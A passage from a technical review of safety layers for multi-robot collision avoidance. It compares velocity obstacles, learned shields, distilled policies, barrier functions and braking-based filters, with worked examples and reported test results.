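If the learned policy proposes (1.0, 0.5), the left-hand side is −0.25 + 0.48 = 0.23, so the command passes unchanged. If it proposes (1.0, −0.3), the result is −0.25 − 0.29 = −0.54. The nearest permitted velocity is then 0.54 m/s away in the direction n, at (1.0, −0.3) + 0.54·(−0.25, 0.97), or about (0.86, 0.22). The policy was steering A right, but the layer sends it left because B will turn assuming that A goes left.

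The table shows how close the centres come in each case. As before, anything below 1 m is a collision.

| A's velocity (m/s) | B makes its half of the change | B keeps its old velocity |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5), passed unchanged | 1.43 m | 0.97 m |
| (1.0, −0.3), if nothing corrected it | 0.12 m | 0.59 m |
| (0.86, 0.22), after correction | 1.00 m | 0.48 m |

If B cooperates, the correction prevents a near-central collision. If B does not, both of the layer's output commands lead to a collision unless A recalculates in time, and the corrected one takes A closer to B than the policy's original command would have. The guarantee depends on B's behavior but not on A's policy.

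### The shield in NavRL++

NavRL++, by Xu and colleagues, uses velocity obstacles as a *shield* for a learned policy, but it addresses a different problem. One robot with a learned policy, either a drone or a four-legged machine, moves among pedestrians and other obstacles. It can't rely on them to follow any avoidance rule, so the shield makes the whole change in velocity itself. For each moving object and for the static surfaces around the robot, the shield finds the smallest change δ that would bring the policy's velocity v_π to the boundary of the velocity obstacle, and derives a half-plane from it. The robot then executes the permitted velocity nearest to v_π.

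If B keeps its course, this shield would change A's command from (1.0, −0.3) to about (0.95, −0.50). This takes A further to the right, because the policy's command is closer to the leg on that side, and the centres pass exactly 1 m apart. But if B follows the reciprocal rule and makes its half of a left turn, they pass only 0.55 m apart. Two robots with this shield could also make incompatible choices, because each picks a side based on its own policy's command, which the other cannot see. NavRL++ therefore provides no guarantee for a team, even though each robot's shield may work well among pedestrians.

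The constraint that defines the half-plane has the sign problem mentioned earlier. Xu and colleagues print it as

(v_safe − (v_π + δ)) · δ ≥ 0,

and they calculate δ whether v_π is inside the obstacle or outside it. A half-plane is useful in both cases, because a correction for one pedestrian could otherwise steer the robot into another. But when v_π is outside, δ points inwards, so the formula permits the wrong side of the line.

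For example, suppose the policy proposes (1.0, 1.0) while B keeps coming at 1 m/s. This command is safe and would take A past B with 1.79 m between centres. Here δ is (0.12, −0.45), and the command fails the printed constraint. The nearest velocity that satisfies it is about (1.12, 0.55), which brings the robots so close that they touch. With several obstacles, the formula could even force the robot to choose a velocity inside one of them. The remedy is to replace the final δ with a vector n that always points out of the obstacle:

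(v_safe − (v_π + δ)) · n ≥ 0.

The command (1.0, 1.0) then passes unchanged. Xu and colleagues' 2024 version of the shield avoids the problem in this example because it leaves the command unchanged if it lies outside every obstacle. The published formula does not establish which version the robots ran, so a guarantee would need a proof about the code as well as the geometry.

### When no velocity is permitted

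The NavRL++ robot stops if the half-planes leave it no permitted velocity, but stopping can still lead to a collision. In the two-disc example, if A stops and B keeps coming at 1 m/s, B closes the 3 m gap and hits A in 3 seconds. That is within the 5-second horizon, so zero velocity is inside the velocity obstacle, and the shield would have rejected zero velocity if the policy had proposed it.

The outcome still counts as passively safe, because A is at rest when B hits it (assuming it had time to stop).

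A Simplex decision module must hand control to the baseline while the baseline can still keep the machine safe. The NavRL++ shield checks whether the current velocity leads to a collision within the horizon, but not whether the robot could still stop safely if the next set of half-planes had no solution. A series of permitted velocities can therefore take the robot into a position where its fallback is no longer safe.

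Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) offer one way to repair this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showing that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline is safe. In designs of this kind, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the machine can always return to the most recent trajectory it has calculated to be safe. A velocity-obstacle layer built this way would accept a command only after confirming that a safe stop, or some other escape, will still be available afterwards. To confirm that, the layer would need a model of how the other machines might move during the escape, as well as their current velocities.

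Stopping also has a practical drawback. Xu and colleagues report that the shield can leave the robot standing still in highly crowded places. They make it an optional module so that operators can trade safety against performance, but it provides a minimum level of safety only while it is on.

### What shields have achieved in tests

NavRL++ does not compare results with and without the shield, but Xu and colleagues did for the 2024 version. They flew a simulated drone 20 times in each of three crowded environments and counted the collisions.

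| Environment | Policy alone | Policy with shield | Hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacles | 0.95 per run | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Moving obstacles | 2.70 | 0.85 | 3.15 |
| Both | 4.60 | 2.10 | 4.40 |

With static obstacles, the shielded policy had 13 collisions in total and the unshielded policy had 19, a difference that could easily be chance. With moving obstacles, the counts were 17 and 54, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. The shielded policy also did better than the hand-written planner, whereas the policy alone had about as many collisions as the planner. This supports the central practical claim for a geometric layer, that a learned policy and a simple rule can work better together than the policy does alone.

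The shielded drone still had about two collisions per run in the hardest environment, so the result does not support a claim of guaranteed safety. Xu and colleagues point out that they made these environments far more difficult than real ones, and in their physical flights among pedestrians the drone avoided every collision. But a safety guarantee would hold in the difficult environments too, as long as its assumptions did. Those assumptions probably failed here, because the drone estimated obstacle velocities from noisy camera data and could not change its own velocity instantly.

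The shield also took 16 milliseconds to run on the drone's own computer, more than twice the policy network's 7 milliseconds. Together, the two would fit within the 50-millisecond control period of the crossing test, but perception took another 42 milliseconds. If the three stages ran one after another, they would take 65 milliseconds, which exceeds the control period.

*Aero-VPA* (2026), another drone experiment, shows that a drone can still crash after a shield takes over. Its shield uses a barrier instead of velocity obstacles. The learned policy succeeded in 7 of 36 simulated missions on its own and in 20 with the second version of the shield. The second figure is probably inflated, because the developers had used these same missions to improve the shield. The shielded drone crashed in 9 missions, and the shield was in control during 7 of those crashes.

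In the first version, the shield did not apply its barrier check when it backed the drone away from an obstacle. Of ten collisions, four were with something beside the drone and four with something behind it. The second version also checks the retreat, which is slower and stops if the way back is blocked. None of that version's seven collisions was with something behind the drone, but six were with obstacles in the drone's field of view.

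## The case for training safety into the policy and removing the layer

A safety layer uses time and information in every control period, and the shielded drones in the last tests still crashed. If a policy could learn to avoid collisions as reliably as the layer, engineers could use the layer as a teacher during training and leave it off the finished robot.

Removing the layer saves the most when one central filter corrects the whole team. For the crossing test, Gadipudi and colleagues train with a filter that solves a single optimisation problem for all the robots at once. The problem has a constraint for every pair of robots, so 3 robots need 3 constraints and 20 need 190. Solving it takes 0.3 milliseconds for 3 robots and 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control period, for 20. The computer must first collect every robot's state and proposed action. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds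 per robot at any team size and needs no messages.

This argument is weaker against the reciprocal rule, under which each robot solves a small problem involving only its neighbours. But the rule needs each neighbour's position, velocity and radius, which a robot's sensors do not provide directly. A learned policy can work from the raw sensor readings.

### Learning to avoid collisions from laser scans

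Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each robot's network receives the robot's last three laser scans, its velocity, and the direction and distance of its goal. Each scan measures 512 distances across the 180 degrees ahead, up to 4 m away. The network outputs a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning rate. The robot never reverses, because the laser does not cover the area behind it.

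In training, a robot gains 15 points for reaching its goal and 2.5 points for each metre of progress. It loses 15 points for a collision and a few for turning sharply. The collision penalty therefore cancels the reward for 6 m of progress, a ratio that the designers choose.

Fan and colleagues trained the robots in simulation because they estimated that learning the skill would take billions of collisions. They started with 20 robots in open space, then used 58 in harder layouts. All the robots ran the same network, which learned from their combined experience. Training took 12 hours on one desktop computer.

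The tests included a crossing like the one described earlier, with 50 runs for each team size. In teams of up to 15, every robot with the learned policy reached its goal without a collision, and in teams of 20, 98.3% did. The tests also included NH-ORCA, a version of the reciprocal rule for robots that cannot move sideways, for comparison. With NH-ORCA, every robot succeeded in teams of 4 but only 78% did in teams of 20, even though it received exact positions and velocities and the learned policy received only laser readings.

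The policy did better than the reciprocal rule, although only the rule has a proof. This result does not contradict the proof, because the failures include robots that ran out of time and the tests did not fully meet the proof's assumptions.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless kept some hand-written rules, because the learned policy collided more often on real robots than in simulation. When an obstacle is very close, their final system caps the speed at 0.5 m/s and shortens the laser readings by a fifth, so that obstacles appear nearer than they are. With these rules, every robot in the teams of 20 succeeded. But the same network still chooses the commands in this cautious mode, so the mode is not an independent safety layer. In other tests, the collision rate rose steeply when the robots chose new commands fewer than three times a second, compared with ten in training.

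### Drone swarms that fly without a filter

Later projects moved learned avoidance to drones. To prepare a policy for real hardware, engineers add realistic errors to the simulation so that the policy can't rely on perfect data or one exact model of the machine.

*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained safety into the policy for drones that weigh 47 grams and carry a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. The network sets the thrust of the four rotors from short-range distance readings, a planned path that ignores obstacles, and the positions and velocities of the two nearest neighbours, which arrive by radio. A filter built on control barrier functions affected only the training reward. The simulated drones executed their own commands, even when these caused collisions, and received a penalty that grew with the difference between those commands and the filter's.

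Training with the filter's penalties greatly improved the success rate. In 50 simulated runs, eight drones had to swap places through a field of obstacles. All eight arrived without a collision in 48% of the runs when the policy was trained with the penalties, compared with 14% when it was trained without them. On a simpler straight course, the figures were 88% and 33%. The success rate per drone in the swap was 84%, higher than the rate per run because a run fails if any drone fails. With 24 drones, only 6% of the swap runs succeeded.

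In the swap runs with eight drones, the learned policy completed 24 and the better of two conventional planners completed 22 (44%), a difference that could easily be chance. On real hardware, up to six drones flew through six obstacle layouts. Chiu and colleagues describe the collision rate as near zero but give no counts.

The drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko et al., 2026) do not use radio. A leader follows a hand-written planner, and four followers use laser scanners and a learned policy to stay near their neighbours without touching them. The simulator added noise to the neighbours' positions and velocities, delayed the data by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and hid drones that were behind obstacles. In 100 simulated trials per environment, the whole swarm succeeded every time in open space, 97% of the time among pillars at least 5 m apart and 72%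 of the time in a realistic forest, where the best hand-written method succeeded 31% of the time. The real swarm made one flight in each of five places and had no collisions.

Learned policies can thus outperform hand-written ones in difficult surroundings. But the swarm failed in 28% of the forest trials, by colliding or losing its leader, and a safety layer is supposed to handle such conditions.

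### Why a policy comes to depend on its filter

Neither of these swarms trained with a filter that corrected its commands. Such a filter would prevent collisions during training, which matters if the training uses real machines. But training with the filter on and then switching it off fails badly.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse the cause, which they call *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A filter that chooses the nearest safe action turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. The table shows this for the two discs from the earlier examples, which are 4 m apart and approaching head-on. It gives three proposals for A and assumes that B makes its half of the change.

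| A's proposal (m/s) | Executed with the filter | Passing distance without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (0.86, 0.22) | (0.86, 0.22) | 1.00 m |
| (0.92, −0.01) | (0.86, 0.22) | 0.50 m |
| (1.0, −0.3) | (0.86, 0.22) | 0.12 m |

With the filter on, all three proposals produce the same movement and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. Without the filter, the other two lead to collisions. This problem does not depend on how the filter defines safety, so a velocity-obstacle layer would cause it too.

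Engineers can build such a filter into training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic must learn from experience that the three proposals score the same. Or they can treat it as the last stage of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposal would alter the executed action. Moving an unsafe proposal slightly, straight towards the boundary, doesn't change the executed action, so the learner gets no signal in the direction that leads to safety. Markgraf and colleagues find that aliasing harms the second design more, but that with suitable corrections it can match or beat the first.

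The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. The corrections in the table are 0, 0.24 and 0.54 m/s, so each of the three proposals would receive a different penalty. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the filter stays on after training. Under that assumption, aliasing makes the policy worse at its task but not unsafe.

A policy trained behind a safety filter can be unsafe once the filter is removed. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, behind their central filter and then removed the filter. With three double-integrator robots and four obstacles, 98.3% of the episodes had a collision, yet every robot reached its goal. The policy had learned to reach the goal but had not learned to avoid collisions.

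Gadipudi and colleagues also tested CBF-RL, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues that trains a single robot behind a filter and rewards it for proposing actions that already meet the filter's condition. With one robot and local sensing, the robot collided in at most 2.7% of episodes. With three double-integrator robots and four obstacles, there were collisions in 44% of episodes, and only 11% of the robots reached their goals. Turning the filter back on didn't help them reach their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that the extra reward discourages a robot from approaching anything, which makes a crowded crossing almost impossible.

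That comparison is not a fair test of CBF-RL as originally designed. The multi-robot version is an adaptation from the paper on the competing method, and it was trained once at each of three strengths of the added reward. The strongest setting worked best, so an even stronger one might have done better.

### Copying the filter's corrections into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues replace SAC with *implicit Q-learning*, in which the critic evaluates only the filtered actions that the robots have executed. The policy imitates these actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. Actions that the filter had to correct count up to six times as much.

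This deals with aliasing, but the training data lacks near-collisions because the filter prevents them, so the policy never learns how to get out of one. Without the filter, a small error can take a robot into a state that never occurred in training. Implicit Q-learning alone had collisions in 8% of episodes with three robots and in every episode with sixteen.

The second part of the method, *distillation*, fills the gap with invented situations. Each training update uses 256 of them. In about 40%, robots are within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes to the robots' positions and velocities. For each situation, a simple hand-written controller proposes a move towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the network learns to reproduce the result. No robot executes these moves, so the training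 causes no collisions.

The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter. All the policies were trained with three double-integrator robots and local sensing.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
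| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Used alone, it led to the fewest collisions in tests with sixteen robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. Designers again have to choose how to balance reward and distillation. Giving distillation ten times as much weight reduced the collision rate with sixteen robots from 36% to 1.3%, but it also reduced the share of robots that reached their goals in the training scenes from 97.9% to 93.3%.

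The full method also transferred to other team sizes. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starts and goals, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes for teams of up to sixteen and in 3.3% for teams of twenty. Over 99% of the robots reached their goals. The crossing was harder, and collisions appeared in teams of more than twelve.

The policies with no collisions in 1,800 episodes all used local sensing. Policies given a view of the whole scene had 49 collisions in the same number of episodes, nearly all in the setting with three robots and four obstacles. The two groups also used different network designs, and this is the more likely explanation, because the local-sensing network still had no collisions in that setting when it was given a view of the whole scene. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude instead that local sensing is safer.

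### How far an imperfect copy can stray

A network never copies a filter perfectly, so the method's safety depends on the effects of the network's errors. Let h be the gap between two robots minus the required margin, which is 0.2 m for single integrators. The robots keep the margin while h is at least 0 and touch when h falls to −0.2 m. The filter lets h shrink by at most αh per second, where the gain α is 3. The *residual* ν is how much faster than this limit h shrinks under the policy, in metres per second.

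The limit of 0.6 m/s given earlier comes from a more general theorem of Gadipudi and colleagues. If single-integrator robots start with their margins intact and the residual never exceeds some value ν̄, then at all times

h ≥ −ν̄/α.

The proof looks at one control period. The distance between two robots after a short straight movement is never less than their initial closing speed would predict, which gives

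h(t+1) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(t) − Δt·ν̄.

If h(t) is at least −ν̄/α, the right-hand side is at least −ν̄/α + Δt·ν̄ − Δt·ν̄ = −ν̄/α, so h can never drop below that value. The errors do not build up because, once h is negative, the filter's rule requires it to recover at a speed that grows with the depth of the intrusion. At h = −ν̄/α, the required recovery exactly cancels the policy's error.

If the residual is at most 0.3 m/s, two robots go no more than 10 cm into their 20 cm margin. Closing 1 m/s too fast for one control period uses only 5 cm of margin. The margin around obstacles is only 7.5 cm, so the residual there has to stay below 0.225 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s between robots.

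A robot cannot copy the central filter's correction exactly, because the correction depends on what the other robot was about to do. The theorem still holds if each robot takes responsibility for half of the pair's constraint and violates its half by less than 0.3 m/s. As with the reciprocal rule, the guarantee then depends on every robot in the team.

The condition has to hold in every state the robots visit, but training only reduces the average error over the sampled states. Gadipudi and colleagues get from one to the other with the probability bound described earlier, which assumes *coverage*: the deployed robots meet no kind of state more than C times as often as training sampled it. For one robot and one obstacle at one time step, the bound is

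C × (mean squared residual) / (αρ)²,

where ρ is the margin.

The measurements show how loose this bound is. Policies trained with five single-integrator robots and four obstacles had a typical (root-mean-square) residual of 0.05 m/s, and C was at most 0.83 for obstacles. The bound is therefore 0.83 × (0.05/0.225)², or about 4% per time step for one robot and one obstacle, but only 0.7% of whole test episodes had a collision.

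Coverage is also hard to establish in advance. When the same policies controlled sixteen robots, the typical residual rose to 0.17 m/s and 16.3% of episodes had a collision. The training loss was the same in both cases because it is computed on the training states. Engineers can measure C only by running the unfiltered policy in the conditions they care about, and they can count collisions directly in those same runs.

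For double-integrator robots, the extra error term removes almost all of the guarantee. In simulation, a robot sliding past an obstacle in the least favourable way lost 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin because of the control period alone. All the twenty-robot tests and real drone flights used this motion model, so the evidence for their safety comes from measurements rather than the guarantee.

### What zero observed collisions can establish

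Where the proof stops, the case for removing the layer rests on counted collisions. If the true collision rate is p per episode, the chance of n episodes in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, at the 95% level, any p that makes this chance less than 5%, so the highest rate it still allows is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for large n is close to the 3/n of the earlier rule of thumb. A similar calculation works when there have been some collisions. The table applies it to the results so far.

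| Test | Trials | Trials with a collision | Highest rate allowed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensing, all six settings | 1,800 episodes | 0 | 0.17% |
| Only settings with several robots | 1,200 episodes | 0 | 0.25% |
| Any one setting | 300 episodes | 0 | 1.0% |
| Twenty robots, random layouts | 300 episodes | 10 | 5.6% |
| Real drones of Gadipudi and colleagues | 18 flights | 1 | 24% |
| Real drones of Choi and colleagues | 5 flights | 0 | 45% |

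The second row is there because 600 of the 1,800 episodes had only one robot, which could hit obstacles but not other robots. For an engineer with a particular robot and layout, the relevant limit is usually the 1% in the third row, which would mean one collision in every hundred crossings, more than most warehouses would accept.

These limits apply only to the policies tested, so they don't show how reliably the training method produces safe ones. In each setting, all three training runs produced a policy with no collisions in 100 episodes. With only three runs, the same formula implies that up to 63% of future runs could produce a policy that does collide in such a test. Anyone who retrains the network therefore has to test it again.

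Supporters of removing the layer can reply that they can simulate a very large number of episodes. To bring the limit down to one collision in a million, they would need about 3 million episodes without a collision. With three robots and 1,000 steps per episode, computing the policy's actions would take about two months on one processor thread, or a day on 64. If no collisions occurred, that would be strong evidence that they are rare in that simulated setting.

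A perfect record in one setting would be much weaker evidence of safety in any other. Versions of the policy trained with different distillation weights all had perfect records with three robots, but their collision rates with sixteen ranged from 1.3% to 36%. More episodes with three robots might have revealed some of that difference, but measuring its size required a test with a larger team.

Gadipudi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by flying three or five small, real drones without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. The flights did not test real sensors, because cameras tracked the drones while a laptop calculated what each would sense and ran its policy. The arena was also scaled down, the drones flew at half the simulated pace, and three flights used virtual obstacles.

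In the remaining flight, the obstacles stood in a tight row and two drones met in the central opening. The policy steered them towards each other until they touched. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the contact to the policy's commands, not to errors in carrying them out. The cameras supplied accurate positions, so a filter could have intervened if it had a feasible correction.

Engineers can keep the layer after distillation. A policy that has learned the filter's corrections would seldom need them, so the filter should interfere less than it would with an ordinary policy. Each robot can also calculate its own share of the residual as it moves. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to use this number to find situations that need more training, but a robot could also use it to decide when to hand control to a fallback.

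## The case for a layer built on barriers and braking

A layer can correct a learned policy only if a safe correction exists. With velocity obstacles there may be none, as in the example of three robots in a line. Supporters of the third position therefore build the layer from barrier functions, braking manoeuvres or precomputed shields instead.

### When no permitted velocity exists

In the earlier example of conflicting half-planes, the three robots had plenty of room. Suppose instead that robot A stands still directly between B and C. A's centre is 1.2 m from each neighbour's, and R is 1 m, so each gap is 20 cm. B and C both approach A at 0.5 m/s, and the time horizon is 2 seconds.

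The front of B's velocity obstacle is at (1.2 − 1)/2 = 0.1 m/s. A moves at 0.5 m/s relative to B, so the smallest change that clears the obstacle is 0.4 m/s directly away from B, and A's half is 0.2 m/s. If the x-axis points from C to B, A's velocity must satisfy a_x ≤ −0.2 because of B and a_x ≥ 0.2 because of C. No velocity satisfies both conditions, and moving at right angles to the x-axis does not help because neither condition depends on a_y.

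The robots could still avoid a collision. If A stands still while B and C slow to 0.1 m/s, no discs touch for 2 seconds. A could also leave the line at right angles at 0.76 m/s, which is outside both velocity obstacles, although B and C would then have to avoid each other. The half-planes exclude the first solution because the reciprocal rule assigns A half of every change. They exclude the second because each half-plane covers only part of the safe region.

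One common fallback is to choose the velocity that violates the constraints least. Here that is a_x = 0, which misses both constraints by 0.2 m/s. If B and C each make their half of the change, they slow to 0.3 m/s, and the gaps close in 0.67 seconds instead of 2. With frequent recalculation and instant changes of speed, B and C would keep slowing and never reach A. But the proof no longer applies, and if B and C can brake at no more than 0.6 m/s², they cannot stop within 20 cm.

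The other usual fallback is to stop, which changes nothing for A because it is already at rest.

Such conflicts also arise in ordinary tests. Sánchez Roncero, Cabral Muchacho and Ögren (2024), in *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions*, simulated agents with limited acceleration that knew each other's exact positions and velocities. One method they compared, which treats the cone of the velocity obstacle as a strict limit, ran out of permitted actions in the scenarios with 8 and 12 agents.

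### A limit on the closing speed

A *control barrier function* h, like the one in the distributed Simplex architecture, is non-negative in safe states, and the controller limits how fast it may fall. For two discs, the simplest choice is the gap between them:

h = |p| − R.

The gap shrinks at the closing speed s, which is the part of the relative velocity v that points straight at the neighbour. The barrier condition is

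s ≤ γh,

where the gain γ, in units of 1 per second, sets how cautious the layer is. If the robots always obey it, h never falls faster than it would in exponential decay, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt),

which is positive at every future time. With a gap of 3 m and a gain of 1 per second, at least 1.1 m remains after one second and 2 cm after five. For robots that choose a new velocity every Δt seconds, the one-period inequality from the distillation proof, with a residual of zero, keeps the gap positive if γΔt is less than 1.

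In the two-disc example, the robots approach head-on at 1 m/s each, with their centres 4 m apart and a gap of 3 m between them. At this gap, the barrier permits closing speeds of up to 3 m/s, so it does not restrict the robots' closing speed of 2 m/s. It starts to restrict the approach when the gap shrinks to 2 m. A velocity obstacle with a 5-second horizon already rejects the approach at the 3 m gap, where it rules out closing speeds above 0.6 m/s.

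In a head-on approach, a velocity obstacle permits closing speeds up to h/T, the same limit that a barrier with gain 1/T sets. The two rules differ when the robots are not heading straight for each other. The table shows how far apart the robots' centres are when each rule first rejects a steady relative speed of 2 m/s.

| Course | Velocity obstacle, T = 5 s | Velocity obstacle, T = 1 s | Barrier, gain 1 per second |
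|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 11 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Passing with centres 1 m apart | Never | Never | 2.9 m |
| Passing with centres 2 m apart | Never | Never | Never |

On the second course, the discs would just touch without overlapping. The velocity obstacle allows this course because it accounts for the whole path, while the barrier uses only the closing speed and so makes the robots slow down or turn further.

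The barrier is more permissive than a strict velocity-obstacle rule when a robot is turning. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues give the example of an agent turning across the front of an obstacle. Its velocity has to pass briefly through the velocity obstacle to reach the new heading, so a strict rule forbids the turn even if there is plenty of room. A barrier with a high enough gain allows it.

The barrier also resolves the conflict between B and C. Two robots can share the condition by each moving towards the other at no more than γh/2, so that their speeds add up to at most γh. With a gain of 1, A may approach B and C at up to 0.1 m/s each, and standing still satisfies both limits. B and C must slow to 0.1 m/s. Because the barrier divides the permitted closing speed, zero velocity is always allowed while no discs overlap, however many neighbours there are. The reciprocal rule instead divides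 the change from the robots' current velocities, which can require a stationary robot to move in two directions at once.

For robots that can change velocity instantly, the barrier therefore solves the feasibility problem completely. It does not guarantee liveness.

### Acceleration limits bring the conflict back

A robot with momentum cannot always choose zero velocity. Suppose the two head-on robots have reached the barrier's limit, with a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s. As the gap shrinks, the permitted closing speed falls at a rate of γs = 2 m/s², so each robot must brake at 1 m/s² to stay within the limit. If each can brake at only 0.75 m/s², no action satisfies the barrier, even though full braking would stop them after the gap had shrunk by 1.33 m, leaving 67 cm between them.

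Engineers usually try to prevent this with a *higher-order* barrier, which starts braking before the limit. It treats the unused closing speed, m = γh − s, as a second quantity that may fall only gradually. If c is the rate at which the two robots together reduce their closing speed, the condition is

c ≥ γs − κm,

where κ is a second gain. While m is large, the right-hand side is negative and the robots need not brake. When m reaches zero, they still need c = γs, which may exceed what their brakes can deliver, so the designer has to choose gains that suit the machine.

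Even with strong brakes, a robot between two others can face the same conflict as in the distributed Simplex architecture. Suppose A is again between B and C, with the same speeds but with centres now 1.5 m apart. With γ = 1, both pairs are exactly at their limits, and each closing speed must fall at 0.5 m/s². If each robot is responsible for half of that, A has to accelerate at 0.25 m/s² away from both B and C at once, which is impossible.

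Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the higher-order construction with a barrier that measures whether the robot's velocity is on the safe side of a velocity obstacle. Acceleration changes velocity directly, so one limit on the barrier's rate of change is enough. The robot may pass an obstacle on either side, so the controller has to solve a separate problem for each side. In simulation, this barrier handled fast obstacles close to the robot better than a higher-order barrier based on distance. But one acceleration still has to satisfy the constraints from all the neighbours.

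Sánchez Roncero and colleagues keep the velocity obstacle only as guidance. Their controller may violate it at a cost, which is higher for collisions that are closer in time. A separate barrier based on braking distance remains strict:

h = d − δ − s²/(2u_max),

where d is the distance between the two objects, δ is a safety margin and u_max is the maximum acceleration. This reserves twice the distance that two fully braking robots would need. The method produced smooth paths in every scenario tested, including those where the strict cone had failed. However, the barrier theorem behind it requires a permitted action in every state, and a barrier that is valid for each pair does not establish this for several pairs at once.

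Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, tested agents that brake as hard as they can whenever such constraints conflict. They used the same formula for spare closing speed as the distributed Simplex architecture described earlier. Nearly all the agents avoided collisions, but few reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suspect the remaining collisions came from the time between decisions, which the safety proof ignores.

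### A braking manoeuvre that always remains

A braking-based layer checks that the robots could still stop safely after the next action. Kim and colleagues build their backup-recoverability filter on this check, which the NavRL++ shield lacks.

Each robot has a backup manoeuvre suited to the way it moves. A robot that can move in any direction reduces its velocity to zero, but a car-like robot has to brake within its steering limits. In each control period, the filter simulates the backup manoeuvres of each pair of robots whose safety circles are less than 3 m apart. The simulation covers 40 steps of 0.05 seconds, which is long enough for all the robots to stop.

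The filter makes two checks at each simulated step. The first is that the robots keep their required separation. The second is a barrier condition on closing speed, which for two discs approaching head-on with the settings in the study is

s ≤ (d² − R²)/d,

where d is the distance between the centres. A pair that passes both checks all the way to standstill is *backup-recoverable*.

The robots usually don't need to brake fully. The filter blends the desired action with the backup:

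executed action = backup + λ·(desired action − backup).

At λ = 1 the robot carries out its proposed action, and at λ = 0 it carries out the backup. The filter tries 1, then 0.9, then smaller values in steps of 0.05, and uses the first value that every robot can physically execute and that leaves every pair backup-recoverable.

Suppose the two discs approach at 1 m/s each, can each brake at up to 2 m/s², and would otherwise hold their speed. The separation check alone would let them continue until their centres were about 1.6 m apart. With the second check, the filter starts to intervene at about 2.5 m. At 2.45 m it accepts λ = 0.6, so each robot brakes at 0.8 m/s², which is 40% of its limit.

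A short induction shows that the robots always have a safe action. Suppose a pair is backup-recoverable and both robots carry out one step of their backups. The pair is still backup-recoverable, because the filter has already checked the rest of their braking path, which ends in the same standstill. This holds for every pair at once because each robot uses the same backup for every neighbour. So λ = 0 always passes the filter's check, and the filter picks a larger value only if that value passes too.

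The desired action can come from any source whose commands respect the robot's physical limits. Kim and colleagues used a hand-written navigation rule with higher-order barrier constraints, but a learned policy or a velocity-obstacle rule could replace it. The separation check alone would be enough for the proof, but the second check gives earlier warning. In runs with 30 robots and no filter, the separation check failed before only 67% of separation violations, typically 0.1 seconds ahead. Using both checks raised this to 98% of violations and 0.85 seconds.

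The theorem assumes that the simulated dynamics match the real robots, that the filter has their states, and that every pair is backup-recoverable at the start or when it first comes within the 3 m range. The two discs easily meet the last condition, because at a gap of 3 m the second check allows a closing speed of 3.75 m/s. The theorem guarantees separation only when the robots choose new actions, and it does not guarantee that they reach their goals.

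Kim and colleagues tested teams of five robot types with random starts and goals in an 11 m square. They ran 50 trials with 30 robots for each method in the table. A violation means two safety circles overlapped, which can happen before the robots' bodies touch.

| Safety layer | Trials with a violation | Robots that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Backup-recoverability filter | 0% | 85.6% |
| Same filter, one braking model for all robot types | 28% | 75.8% |
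| Higher-order barrier constraints alone | 86% | 90.2% |
| Barrier constraints derived from backup manoeuvres | 84% | 60.5% |
| Barrier treating neighbours as worst-case obstacles | 100% | 6.7% |

A clean record in 50 trials is consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8%, so the safety claim rests mainly on the theorem, and the trials check that the program's behavior matches it. The second row shows how much the guarantee depends on an accurate braking model. Compared with barrier constraints alone, the filter eliminated all violations but reduced the share of robots that arrived by 4.6 percentage points.

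Used alone, the barrier constraints also include a fallback that brakes the robot when they conflict, but nothing checks in advance that braking will be enough.

The filter has to use the same λ for a whole connected group, meaning all the robots linked by a chain of pairs within range. For example, if A is following B at the same speed, they are safe if both continue or both brake. But if B brakes hard for a robot ahead while A continues, A may no longer be able to stop in time.

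When Kim and colleagues let each robot choose its own λ, pairs of robots sometimes executed a combination of blends that failed the recoverability test, even though each robot had accepted a blend that was safe if the other used it too. This happened at least once in 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots, and never with a common λ. These failures were not necessarily collisions, but they meant the proof no longer applied.

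Choosing a common λ requires communication. Each robot can work out which blends it could execute, and each pair can work out which blends keep the pair recoverable, but the group has to combine these results. With 30 robots in an 11 m square, each has about 4 m², so most of the team will often form a single group, and one tight encounter can then slow every robot in it. Robots near others carried out the full backup in 8.6% of their control periods with a common λ, compared with 0.7% when they chose λ separately.

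### Barriers that a network learns

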